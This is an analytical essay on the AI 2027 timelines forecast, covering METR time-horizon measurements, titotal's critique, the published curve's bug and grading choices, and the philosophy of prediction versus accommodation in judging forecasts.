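titotal showed the same problem with METR's actual measurements, which at the time consisted of 11 points. One of two curves fitted to them was the superexponential formula, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of about 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4% per doubling. The other, which titotal calls "quadexp", also speeds up but much more gently. Each has three adjustable parameters, and the difference in fit is negligible. By 2030 the horizon is infinite on the first and a few months on the second. All the data up to 2025 therefore gave a likelihood ratio of about 1 between an imminent superhuman coder and one that is still some way off.

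For a broader comparison, titotal drew six curves and attached a story to each. None of them is titotal's own forecast.

| titotal's curve for the 80% horizon | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic's threshold) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland's threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential: each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
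| New normal: exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp: growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Several of these curves fit only if we accept a reason for ignoring some of the data. Those who believe in the new normal say the points before 2024 belong to an earlier, slower era, while those who believe in the hyperexponential say the earliest horizons were too short to mean anything. Neither reason is absurd, and the AI Futures Project also gives less weight to models before GPT-3.5. But if each forecaster may choose which points count, comparing how well the curves fit will do little to show which one is right.

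AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many lines fit the data and adds that this part of the critique would have fit well on the project's own blog. titotal declined to offer a replacement model and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that people deciding whether to start law school have to assume something about when AI will arrive, and that a flawed model plus judgement is better than judgement alone. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but not a reason to prefer one curve over another.

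### The 15-nanosecond test

In the superexponential formula, the date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on T0 and α, not on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user, mambo-12345, changed the starting horizon in the project's simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, those doublings add more than 13 years to the forecast. On the superexponential curve, they delay the arrival of a month-and-a-half horizon by only about 15 months, because almost all of the doublings happen in quick succession at the end. This difference probably explains why the median moved and the peak did not.

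Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, defends much of the model but agrees that the experiment exposed a fault. He thinks the faster growth should not start until AI systems can handle tasks of at least several minutes, since on shorter tasks a human has to stay involved and saves little time. The AI Futures Project answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time. In its view, the ease of doubling depends on how capable the systems are, so a system with a 15-minute horizon should be on the same part of the curve whatever the date.

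This answer is consistent, but it gives odd results far from the starting point. Extended back to 15 nanoseconds, the curve has a first doubling time of about 16 years and takes some 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This matters little, because nobody needs a forecast for systems that weak. But if the ease of doubling depends on task length, the end date depends on how hard it is to go from days to months and from months to years, and a measured task length of an hour or two gives no direct information about that.

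### Why the authors expect faster growth

The project relies mainly on two conceptual arguments. The first is Lifland's point that the horizon should eventually become infinite. Because METR measures tasks by the time people need, a system with an infinite horizon only has to succeed often enough at whatever people can do, however long it takes them, rather than solve every conceivable problem.

Lifland tests the idea by imagining human coders sped up a hundredfold. If an ordinary coder has a 2% chance of completing a task in the allotted time, a sped-up one can make 100 independent attempts. If the coder can recognise a success, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. That is above the 80% mark, and the calculation doesn't depend on the length of the task. The argument is weakest in assuming that the 2% chance holds for longer tasks. If it keeps falling as tasks get longer,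 the horizon is very long but finite, which Lifland considers less likely but possible.

titotal doubts that horizons should go to infinity at all, since a person given an absurdly long time could accomplish a great deal. But even if the argument is right about the distant future, growth might stay close to exponential until just before the end. The project concedes that this is conceivable and says only that its "best guess" is a bend that becomes noticeable earlier.

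The second argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. Long projects use these skills repeatedly at every level, so a system that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once. Zvi adds that there is little reason to expect a system that can recover from its own errors for a year to fail in the second year.

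titotal's objection is that today's systems learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year's job needs someone with experience. So longer tasks might become harder for AI systems to learn, not easier. The disagreement is about how well skills transfer from short tasks to long ones, and neither side has measured it.

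Lifland tried to quantify his intuition by estimating how hard various increases in the horizon would be, without first working out what his estimates would imply for the curve. They implied that each doubling takes about 7% less progress than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% less between weeks and years. By his estimates, the formula therefore bends too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. A model revised in May 2025 already allowed for superexponential growth to start late, with roughly a 90% chance that it begins eventually, often after a period of ordinary exponential growth. Such a forecast is hard to refute early because it leads us to expect steady growth up to a horizon of several days.

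The trend itself adds little evidence about the end. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and a possible acceleration since 2024. Zvi writes that such an acceleration could be a blip, a new normal, or the start of continuing acceleration. Only the last is superexponential growth, and the project agrees that the recent data are not strong evidence for it.

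Other benchmarks show a similar change of pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and found that the best models had improved 1.95 times as fast since April 2024 as before. In tests on simulated data, its method typically detected a true doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. The method is therefore at most about 2.6 times as likely to report an acceleration when there is one as when there isn't. We would also expect a single jump in speed under the new normal.

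### Which curves later data have ruled out

A single measurement, such as GPT-5's, does little to settle which trend progress is following. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The AI Futures Project calculates a doubling time of about seven months when it counts from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, in line with the long-run trend. It gets about four months, in line with the recent trend, when it counts from 1 April, the start of its simulations. But the four-month figure rests on an error, because the calculation uses 3.2 months for the interval from 1 April to 7 August, which is about 4.2 months. The corrected doubling time is 5.3 months, which fits neither trend especially well.

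METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows that the 80% horizon had reached about an hour by February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6. If both curves in the worked example start at the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the steady curve gives 87 minutes for that date and the superexponential curve gives 103. The measured horizon is below both. Assuming an error of half a doubling, the measurement favours the steady curve by less than two to one.

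The two fastest of titotal's six curves do much worse. They put the horizon at a month and a half or more by mid-2026. Getting there from one hour would have taken about eight doublings in five months, and no company is known to have had a superhuman coder by then. This rules out the hyperexponential and the *AI 2027* superexponential with Jurkovic's central values. Superexponential growth with gentler values remains possible. By December 2025 the project's median for the doubling time was 5.5 to 6 months, and it planned to use a reduction of about 8% per doubling in its next model. With these values, the original formula reaches an infinite horizon about 70 or 75 months after the start, instead of 45.

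Whether the evidence favors the new normal or METR's long-run exponential depends on the success rate. At 80%, METR's slower curve fits better. Doubling every seven months from 15 minutes gives about 46 minutes in February 2026, quite close to the actual hour, while doubling every three and a half months gives well over two hours. At 50%, the faster curve fits better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of an hour, so doubling every seven months gives less than four hours by March 2026, but METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested that month. METR puts the doubling time of the 50% horizon since 2024 at 89 days. titotal drew the curves for the 80% horizon, so the 50% results don't rule out METR's exponential as drawn, though they make it hard to believe that nothing changed in 2024.

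Quadexp runs between those two curves and is also still possible. The last gasp is possible too, because the measured 80% horizon was far below that curve's ceiling of 10 hours, which titotal calls arbitrary. METR's November finding of faster progress inside Anthropic counts against an imminent stall. But *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January data, puts recent growth at about ten times a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. Of the four curves that are still possible, three reach Jurkovic's threshold, in mid-2027, mid-2029 and 2031, and the fourth never does.

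## How a match can be produced after the fact

*AI 2027* included a graph on which readers could follow METR's measurements. The graph, in a box explaining why a superhuman coder was expected in early 2027, showed the 80% time horizons of past models and extended them with a dotted green curve. By March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the story, the curve reached tasks that take a skilled person years. According to the caption, each doubling of the horizon was 15% easier than the one before.

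OpenAI's next models had horizons close to the curve. Alexander wrote that this seemed to support one of the scenario's predictions, because the models were on "the faster curve we predicted" rather than METR's seven-month trend. Kokotajlo thought it "way too early to call" but added that the new data seemed consistent with superexponential growth.

### Problems with the curve

On 19 June 2025 titotal published the critique of the timelines model, with a section on this graph. The model had not produced the curve. titotal found no trace of it in the published code, and Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. The caption's 15% matched neither the model nor the curve. In the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On the curve, going from 8 seconds to 16 took about a year and a half, and going from 16 to 30 took about a year, roughly a third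 less.

The data points had problems too. METR had measured GPT-2 and GPT-3, but the graph left them out. The authors explained that such short horizons mean little. titotal objected that they had dropped GPT-3 at 2 seconds but kept GPT-3.5 at 8 seconds. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, double its measured horizon. A later version included the two missing models, which made the fit look worse, but it plotted 50% horizons, which the model doesn't forecast. The authors had also adjusted the curve when they added data points. This is the most damaging fault for a trajectory check, because if the curve is adjusted to new points, they will tend to lie near it wherever they fall.

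Lifland then wrote code to compare the published curve with the model. The model is a simulation that draws its parameters at random, so each run gives a different trajectory. He kept only the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and plotted them with the curve. The curve was at the edge of these runs, and he agreed that it did not represent the model.

Months later the AI Futures Project found a bug in the code that had drawn the curve. The authors had meant each doubling of the horizon to get 15% easier, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. With the horizon in seconds, repeatedly doubling its logarithm takes it from 8 seconds to 64, then to 68 minutes, then to about 194 days. The bug probably explains the uneven steps that titotal had noticed. It also made the curve climb too fast in 2025, although by the start of 2027 the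 curve was about where it would have been without the bug.

The AI Futures Project argues that the mistake had weakened its own case. A typical run of the model was lower in 2025 than the published curve, so the new OpenAI models would have landed above it and made short timelines look more likely. This is right about timelines, but Alexander and Kokotajlo had claimed that the data matched the curve, and points above the curve don't match it either. The project accepts that the new points were only minor evidence at the time. It adds that they mostly concerned the speed of doubling and gave little evidence of whether the doublings were getting shorter.

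### 1.04 or 0.66

By the end of 2025, the published curve no longer made the forecast look good. When the AI Futures Project graded the year, METR's 80% horizon had moved at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model. Both figures use the same measurements and account for METR's updated set of tasks.

Over nine months, a pace of 1.04 covers about nine and a half months of the forecast, and a pace of 0.66 covers about six. If the pace held, the forecast's 23 months from April 2025 to March 2027 would take 22 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower one. The superhuman coder would then arrive in February 2027 or around March 2028, so the choice of curve changes the arrival date by about a year.

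The central run differs from the published curve in more than the bug, so 1.04 is not simply the score with the bug removed. The AI Futures Project also drew the curve it had originally intended, in which each doubling of the horizon is 15% easier than the last. In 2025 that curve lies between the published curve and the central run.

| Curve for the 80% horizon | How the authors made it | Pace of real progress in 2025 |
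|---|---|---|
| Published in April 2025 | Drawn separately from the model, with a bug | 0.66 |
| Intended | The same method without the bug | Between the other two, judging by its position |
| Central run | Chosen from simulation runs ending in March 2027 | 1.04 |

Fixing the bug would therefore have produced only part of the rise in the score. The rest comes from replacing a hand-made curve with a run of the model. The AI Futures Project says its newer model would also have put the pace between 0.66 and 1.04 if the authors had used it in April 2025.

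### Choosing a run by its ending

The AI Futures Project took the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and picked as its central run the one closest to all the others on a logarithmic scale. It had to choose because runs can follow different trajectories to the same date.

In a simplified case without any speed-up from AI research, the horizon has to grow from 15 minutes to a month and a half of human work in 23 months, which is about ten doublings. If all the doublings take the same time, each lasts 2.3 months, and the horizon at the end of 2025 is nearly four hours. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the first lasts about three and a half months, and the horizon at the end of 2025 is only an hour and three quarters. If the best real system has a horizon of one hour at that point, the multiplier is 0.51 against the steady run and 0.75 against the accelerating one.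 The two multipliers differ, although both runs end in the same month, because a run that gets most of its growth late is easier to keep up with early on.

The graders could hardly have avoided a choice of this kind, because they wanted to compare the world's pace with that of *AI 2027*, not with that of a run ending in 2032. Their rule is also mechanical and uses only the model's output, so the 2025 measurements could not influence which run it selected as central.

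The year's results could still have influenced the choice of rule, because the project described the central run around December 2025, when most of them were in. By then the authors could have picked another definition of "central", a different forecaster's parameters or their other timelines model, and each would have given a somewhat different score. There is no sign that they tried several and kept the best, but readers can't rule it out as they could have if the run had been published in April 2025.

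The choice is legitimate for measuring pace, but 1.04 doesn't support the date, because the project had discarded every run with a different ending before it made the comparison. To test the date, it would have to score runs ending in 2028, 2030 and 2035 on the same data and see whether the March 2027 runs did better. March was also earlier than the model's own median, which was August 2027 with Lifland's parameters. The 0.66 figure is the better record of what the authors told the public, because the published curve was the only one readers could see.

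### Other ways to improve a fit

A grader can raise a score substantially without fabricating anything. Suppose the true pace is 0.65 and five decisions can each move the result by 10%. If all five raise it, the reported pace is 0.65 × 1.1⁵, or about 1.05. The grader may have a respectable reason for each decision and sincerely believe it.

One such decision is which data points to count. The AI Futures Project has a better reason for discounting the earliest models than their short horizons. METR measured them with a separate set of very short tasks, which the project considers different in kind from the later tasks. The same reasoning makes GPT-3.5 doubtful, and the project says it discounts that model to some extent, but the graph included it. A rule for excluding data is much more convincing when it also removes points that fit. Removing items from a scorecard, as the graders did in August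 2026, raises the same question.

The starting point of a fit can matter even more. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR calculated the doubling time of the 50% horizon from three different starting years. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon takes to double five times, from about five hours to a month of human work.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | From five hours to a work month |
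|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 15 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 22 months |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Under 4-fold | 32 months |

All three doubling times accurately describe the same measurements, and METR published them together, but quoting only one can mislead. A forecaster who expects AI soon can cite 89 days and point out that companies began training models to act as agents around the time growth sped up, while a sceptic can cite 196 days and call the faster growth of the last two years temporary. Both may be right, but people generally noticed the faster growth first and looked for its cause afterwards. A trend line that starts where the graph gets steeper will be steeper, even if the change was only noise.

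A forecaster with several models can also decide later which one was the forecast. titotal reports that when critics attacked the time-horizon model, the authors replied that they preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps model. With Lifland's parameters, the median arrival date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 in the time-horizon model and December 2028 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. His overall median was 2030. If a superhuman coder arrived in December 2028, it would be over a year later than the first median, match the second, and be earlier than his overall median. He published all three in advance, but readers still need to know which one to score.

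The project's newer model has even more versions. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that users can tie the model to uplift, revenue or time horizon, each of which gives an estimate of how much effective compute (raw computing power adjusted for better training methods) an automated coder needs. The forecasters combine all three versions and give uplift the most weight, partly because it is clearer what value of uplift corresponds to an automated coder. Stating this weighting in advance removes some of their freedom to pick whichever version matches later. But they accept that uplift is harder to measure than time horizon, and they have already had to revise past values of uplift.

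When a prediction is vague, someone has to decide what would count as its coming true. In the scenario, the leading company's new model in late 2025 could give terrorists substantial help in designing bioweapons. The AI Futures Project judged that this seemed on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their ratings of the biological risk from their models. Those ratings are a sensible indicator, but a company can raise one as a precaution. A stricter grader might have asked for experiments showing that people did better at the relevant laboratory work with AI help.

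Forecasters can reinterpret even a precise term after a poor result. titotal plotted the horizons implied by the benchmarks-and-gaps model against METR's measurements and found a poor fit. The AI Futures Project answered that the two horizons are different quantities. Its model measures task length by the time top experts need, while METR's testers were less expert and took longer. Converting the model's horizons to METR's measure would raise its curves perhaps fivefold, which would bring the superexponential curve closer to recent data but further from the data before 2023. The distinction is real, but the project added the explanation to its write-up only after the critique, so it can't claim the improved fit to recent data as a successful prediction.

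Forecasters also explain their misses after the fact, and sometimes the explanation is correct. When titotal ran the time-horizon model backwards, the superexponential version matched the past poorly. The AI Futures Project traced this largely to the bug in how the model handled AI's contribution to research. With the bug fixed, the superexponential version fits past horizons much better, and the exponential version fits the three earliest points considerably worse. The project says the good fit is "in significant part due to luck", since it had not checked the fit before publication.

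This explanation deserves some trust, because anyone can inspect the code and the same fix pushed the forecast date nine months later. The authors explained the low uplift score by saying they had overestimated uplift at the start, which is harder to check because it replaces one guess with another.

### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project apologised for the graph. Lifland had planned to use a real run of the model but ran out of time before publication, and he accepts that he should have given it higher priority. The project still thinks titotal overrates the mistake, because most people who saw the graph on social media had never heard of the timelines model and would have taken the graph as a rough picture of progress in the story, as intended. This is a fair defence of the original graph, but a weaker one of the posts that plotted new models on it, because they encouraged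 people to treat the curve as a prediction.

Lifland also withdrew an argument for superexponential growth. He and Jurkovic had written that the delay between finishing a model and releasing it had shrunk, from about seven months for GPT-4 to about one for xAI's Grok 3, and that correcting for this would make the trend bend further upwards. titotal pointed out that this correction does the opposite. If the older models were ready long before their release, the real gaps between models were longer than they appear on the graph, and growth was slower.

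Another problem was that the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation didn't use the RE-Bench curve shown in its write-up. This S-shaped curve, fitted to past scores, put the date when AI systems would max out the benchmark between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used ranges that each forecaster entered by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first claimed that the write-up left these ranges out, then found them in a table and apologised, but still thought the text implied a direct link between the curve and the simulation. The AI Futures Project denies misrepresenting the code but agrees that the text was unclear and that the RE-Bench step served little purpose.

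The project had offered to pay for criticism and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The authors fixed everything the two had raised and made a few smaller improvements of their own. These changes moved the time-horizon model's median with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors call this a substantial change but reject the verdict that the model was "bad".

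The website now shows the original curve alongside actual runs of the model, and a note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and that their medians were later. In December, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The project's next model does not use RE-Bench, and its simulations start in 2012 so that anyone can compare its runs with what actually happened. The authors also planned a web app for exploring those runs.

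### The case for publishing flawed models

The AI Futures Project considers errors of this size normal in a young field. Kokotajlo recalls that Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, gave a median estimate of the computing power needed to run transformative AI that was at least a hundred million times the figure for GPT-4. Kokotajlo commented that this was far off, and the two had a friendly exchange. The project also cites an earlier model by Tom Davidson that influenced its own. It says that correcting some of that model's key parameters moves the median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

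The authors give three main reasons for publishing anyway. First, they wanted readers to see why they thought 2027 was plausible, even if the reasoning had gaps. Second, other people can criticise a published model or build on it. Zvi makes this point more bluntly, saying that the way to get a thoughtful critique is to post the wrong answer, at length, on the internet. Third, because the model gives values for the years before AGI, everyone can adjust their views as measurements come in. The authors also compare their work to the war games in which the American military plays out an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody expects the game to predict the war, but the players are less surprised if one comes.

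titotal has no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. The objection is to presenting them as rigorous research, attaching them to a gripping story and promoting them on podcasts until people base life decisions on them. The AI Futures Project replies that it never claimed the certainty of physics and that the story went viral, not the model. Both replies are reasonable, but a reader of the story could still see a graph of real data running smoothly into 2027, with no warning that the model had not produced it.

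The argument for releasing imperfect work applies equally to the code behind the graphs used to promote it, and this graph's history supports that argument. The simulation code was public, and within eleven weeks an outsider had found the error in its treatment of research speed-ups. The code that drew the curve was not in the published repository. titotal could tell that something was wrong with the curve but not what, and the authors found the bug themselves months later.

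### Updating and fitting

Forecasters who find a mistake have to change something, so a change is no sign of bad faith. A useful test is whether they would have made the same change if the results had gone the other way. For example, the objection that the model had not produced the curve was valid whether new systems landed above or below the curve. Starting a trend in 2024 because growth looks faster from there fails the test, since that reason would not have existed if growth had been slower.

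If the old version of a forecast is removed after a correction, readers can no longer see what it got wrong. The AI Futures Project reported 0.66 next to 1.04 and called the original curve erroneous, so readers can still hold the authors to what they first published. The corrections also didn't all help the scenario. The central run improved the scenario's score, but the repairs to the model made an early superhuman coder less likely.

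The authors seem to have accepted unfavourable data points as well as favourable ones. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's response, someone added OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the *AI 2027* graph, and Kokotajlo noted a likely return to the seven-month trend. He had cited the same graph and the same kind of evidence in the forecast's favour earlier that year.

A revised forecast also has to be tested on new data. The central run used parameters set in April 2025, so the 1.04 deserves some credit, but the AI Futures Project chose that run when most of that year's measurements were already available. The run's value for the end of 2026, about three work weeks, is a cleaner test because the project published it ten months ahead, in February 2026.

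## Whether it matters that the forecast came before the data

Philosophers of science have long disputed how much credit a theory deserves for matching data that its authors had already seen. Accommodation means building a theory to fit known data. Prediction, in the sense most philosophers now use, means getting a result right without having used it to build the theory. Eric Barnes's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines predictivism as the view that data confirm a theory more strongly when the theory predicted them than when it accommodated them.

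### The case for ignoring the order

In the nineteenth century William Whewell argued that when a theory correctly predicts a surprising result, it cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should not give them much weight. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes explained that predictions seem so impressive because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. That reason is what makes the hypothesis stronger, so a mere guess gains nothing from coming before the data.

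On one view, only the logical relation between theory and data counts. If one forecaster publishes a curve in April and another publishes the same curve in December, both give the same value for 2027, so they are equally accurate. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, accepts that the probability of a hypothesis depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence, but points out that the evidence can include the fact that someone predicted the result.

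Some predictivists have gone further and denied that a theory gets any support from data it was built to fit. Ronald Giere argued that such data could not have refuted the theory. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone who draws a thousand tickets, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets 300 black will conclude that about 30% of the tickets are black. The data support this conclusion very well, even though it was built to fit them.

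### Coin tosses and chemical elements

Maher imagines two experiments with an apparently normal coin. In one, a subject watches 99 tosses, reports the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. In the other, a subject writes down 100 results in advance, with heads for the last, and the first 99 tosses turn out exactly as written. Both subjects give the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. The people Maher asked gave the first subject about a 50% chance of being right about the last toss, and the second nearly 100%.

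Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose we start with a one-in-a-trillion chance that a subject has a reliable method of foreseeing coin tosses. Someone who is guessing has a (1/2)⁹⁹ chance of getting 99 tosses right, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. After 99 correct predictions, the odds are about 6 × 10¹⁷ to one in favor of the subject having a reliable method. The subject who read back the results would have matched them with or without such a method, so her match doesn't change the odds.

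Maher treats a successful prediction as evidence about the method behind the hypothesis. The argument only works if we are unsure how reliable that method is. If we already knew that it was perfectly reliable, or no better than guessing, it would normally make no difference whether the prediction came before the data.

The number of people guessing also matters. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, cite Barnes's point that one successful coin predictor in a large community of predictors looks more like a lottery winner. If 1,000 people each guess ten tosses, we should expect about one to get all ten right. Many people have published forecasts of AI, and readers are more likely to remember the ones that matched what happened.

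Maher uses Mendeleyev's periodic table as his historical case. In 1871 Mendeleyev arranged the 62 known elements by atomic weight and described three more that he thought would fill gaps in the pattern. Chemists were sceptical until they found gallium and then scandium, both much as he had described them. Confidence in his third prediction then rose sharply, and the Royal Society gave him a medal before anyone had found that element. Maher argues that going from 62 elements to 64 added too little data to explain the change, so the predictions must have impressed the chemists. Historians and philosophers still disagree about this case. Douglas and Magnus think it remains unclear how far the predictions persuaded chemists and how far they admired the order that the table brought to known facts.

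Marc Lange changed the coin example to show that whether a prediction came before the data does not matter in itself. Suppose the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We trust both subjects about equally on the 100th toss, because the pattern is plain whether or not anyone predicted it. In an irregular sequence, we have no reason to think the first 99 results are related to the last unless someone's successful predictions suggest a connection we have missed.

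### Lipton's argument about fudging

Peter Lipton argued that prediction has an advantage because a theorist who already knows the data may, perhaps without noticing, add an unnatural feature to a theory to make it fit. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, proposed that it had negative weight. A theorist who doesn't yet know the result has no such temptation, and wouldn't know which feature to add. Similarly, a doctor in a double-blind trial can't favour the new drug because he doesn't know which patients are taking it.

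Lipton argues that the order still matters even though we can inspect a theory for signs that it is fudged, because scientists are imperfect judges of this, especially with their own theories. A scientist who has accommodated an awkward result may think her theory is still coherent when her colleagues can see that it isn't. They therefore have reason to trust her judgement less if she knew the result beforehand.

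This is a form of weak predictivism, which holds that prediction matters as a sign of some other virtue, whereas strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself. The weak version is much easier to defend, and it is enough for grading forecasts because readers can rarely see everything that went into a forecast.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober describe the problem more precisely as overfitting, which means fitting a theory so closely to the data that it also fits their random errors. Suppose a time horizon doubles exactly once a year. Four yearly readings, measured in doublings since the start, should be 0, 1, 2 and 3, but random errors make them 0.3, 0.7, 2.4 and 2.6. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable coefficients, can pass through all four points, but it predicts −1.5 for the following year, a shorter horizon than at the start. The best-fitting straight line misses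 every point but predicts 3.65, close to the true value of 4.

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) compares two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor proposes a theory after seeing the first part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator proposes hers after seeing all of it. Penny can't have fitted her theory to random errors in data she hadn't seen, and if she had overfitted the first part, she would probably have missed the second, as the cubic did. Her success is therefore evidence that she balanced fit and simplicity well. Annie's good fit isn't evidence of this, because an overfitted theory would fit her data at least as well.

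But this evidence is only useful to someone who can't examine the theories. If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, its future accuracy doesn't depend on who proposed it. If they propose different ones, and we can calculate from the data how much each is likely to overfit, Penny's success adds nothing to that calculation. Accommodation can also be harmless, as in Hitchcock and Sober's example of a woman who measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide.

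### Akaike's criterion

The calculation Hitchcock and Sober have in mind uses a result published by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike in 1973. In its usual form, Akaike's information criterion is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of quantities fitted to the data and L is the probability of the data on the best-fitting version of the model. A lower value is better. Extra parameters usually increase L, but each one adds 2 to the score, so a new parameter is worth having only if it makes the data at least e, or about 2.7, times as probable.

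This penalty is too small when there are few data points, so statisticians add a correction of 2k(k+1)/(n−k−1), where n is the number of data points. The METR series that titotal fitted rival curves to had 11 data points.

| Quantities fitted to 11 data points | Correction | Full penalty, including 2k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 21 | 33 |
| 9 | 180 | 198 |

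The amount of scatter around the curve normally counts as a fitted parameter, so a steady exponential has three: a starting horizon, a doubling time and the scatter. titotal's superexponential and "quadexp" curves have four each. Going from three to four raises the full penalty by 5.2, so a bend in the curve has to make the 11 measurements about 14 times as probable before the bent curve scores better than the exponential. titotal's two bent curves score almost the same as each other, because they have the same number of parameters and fit almost equally well.

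Even with enough data to use Akaike's criterion, prediction is still useful. Douglas and Magnus point out that the criterion rests on assumptions that it can't be used to check, so a successful prediction is a sign that someone has applied it properly. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, who prefer a Bayesian measure of simplicity, argue that Akaike's performs worse on small samples.

Overfitting is also a danger beyond the cases that any one formula covers. Douglas and Magnus use Paul Churchland's example of a neural network that learns to tell rocks from mines by their sonar echoes. A network with too much internal structure can store each training example separately and then fail on new echoes. Success on new echoes is evidence that the network has found a general pattern, even if nobody knows how to count its effective parameters.

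### Parameters that nobody fitted

Akaike's criterion is easy to get around by setting parameter values by hand. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients becomes a model with one if somebody fixes the other nine in advance. The fixed values may be well justified or arbitrary, and Douglas and Magnus note that no formal rule distinguishes the two.

Lifland and Jurkovic chose most of the parameters in the *AI 2027* timelines models by judgement. METR measured the starting horizon of 15 minutes, but they judged how much shorter each doubling would be than the last, how likely superexponential growth was, what horizon a superhuman coder would need and how much AI would speed up research. If we count only fitted quantities, their model gets almost no penalty, as though it were simpler than a straight line. If we also count the numbers they chose, the correction becomes meaningless once the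 total reaches a dozen, because there are only 11 data points. So the formula doesn't apply directly, and we have to ask whether they made their judgements with the curve they wanted in mind.

Lifland's estimates of how hard it is to extend the horizon do fairly well by this standard, because he made them before working out what they implied for the curve. He already expected growth to speed up, so the estimates were not fully independent of his forecast, but he can't have tuned them to a particular shape. The graph published with the story does worst, because the authors adjusted its curve when they added data points. The first doubling time of 4.5 months falls in between. Lifland and Jurkovic chose that figure knowing METR's recent trend. Using the trend was sensible, but it means that matching it doesn't count as a success for the model.

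A match with old data can still count as a prediction if the forecaster didn't use them. Philosophers call such data use-novel. The authors had not checked beforehand how well the corrected superexponential model fit past horizons, so its good fit deserves some credit, though less than a match with measurements made after publication. Readers have to take the authors' word for what they checked, and people who have seen data may allow for them without realising it.

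### Using the same data twice

Mayo (2008) argues in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* that using the same data to construct and test a hypothesis is only sometimes a problem, depending on how likely such a good fit would have been if the hypothesis were false. A teacher who calculates a class's average test score from the students' results uses the data this way, but a false average is very unlikely to fit them well. A researcher who searches through 100 unrelated correlations for a striking one could easily be wrong. If each has a 3% chance of looking significant by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

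By Mayo's test, METR's measurements are good evidence for the average doubling time METR calculated from them, but poor evidence that doubling times will keep getting shorter. Even if growth is steady, a forecaster who tries several curves with shrinking doubling times will probably find one that fits.

Climate modellers face the same problem when they adjust uncertain quantities in a model to match past climate and then want to cite that match as a reason to trust the model. Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued in 2013 that the same data may sometimes do both jobs. Bayes' rule shows how this is possible. Suppose two models each have two possible settings, equally likely beforehand, and that the data have these probabilities:

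| | First setting | Second setting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

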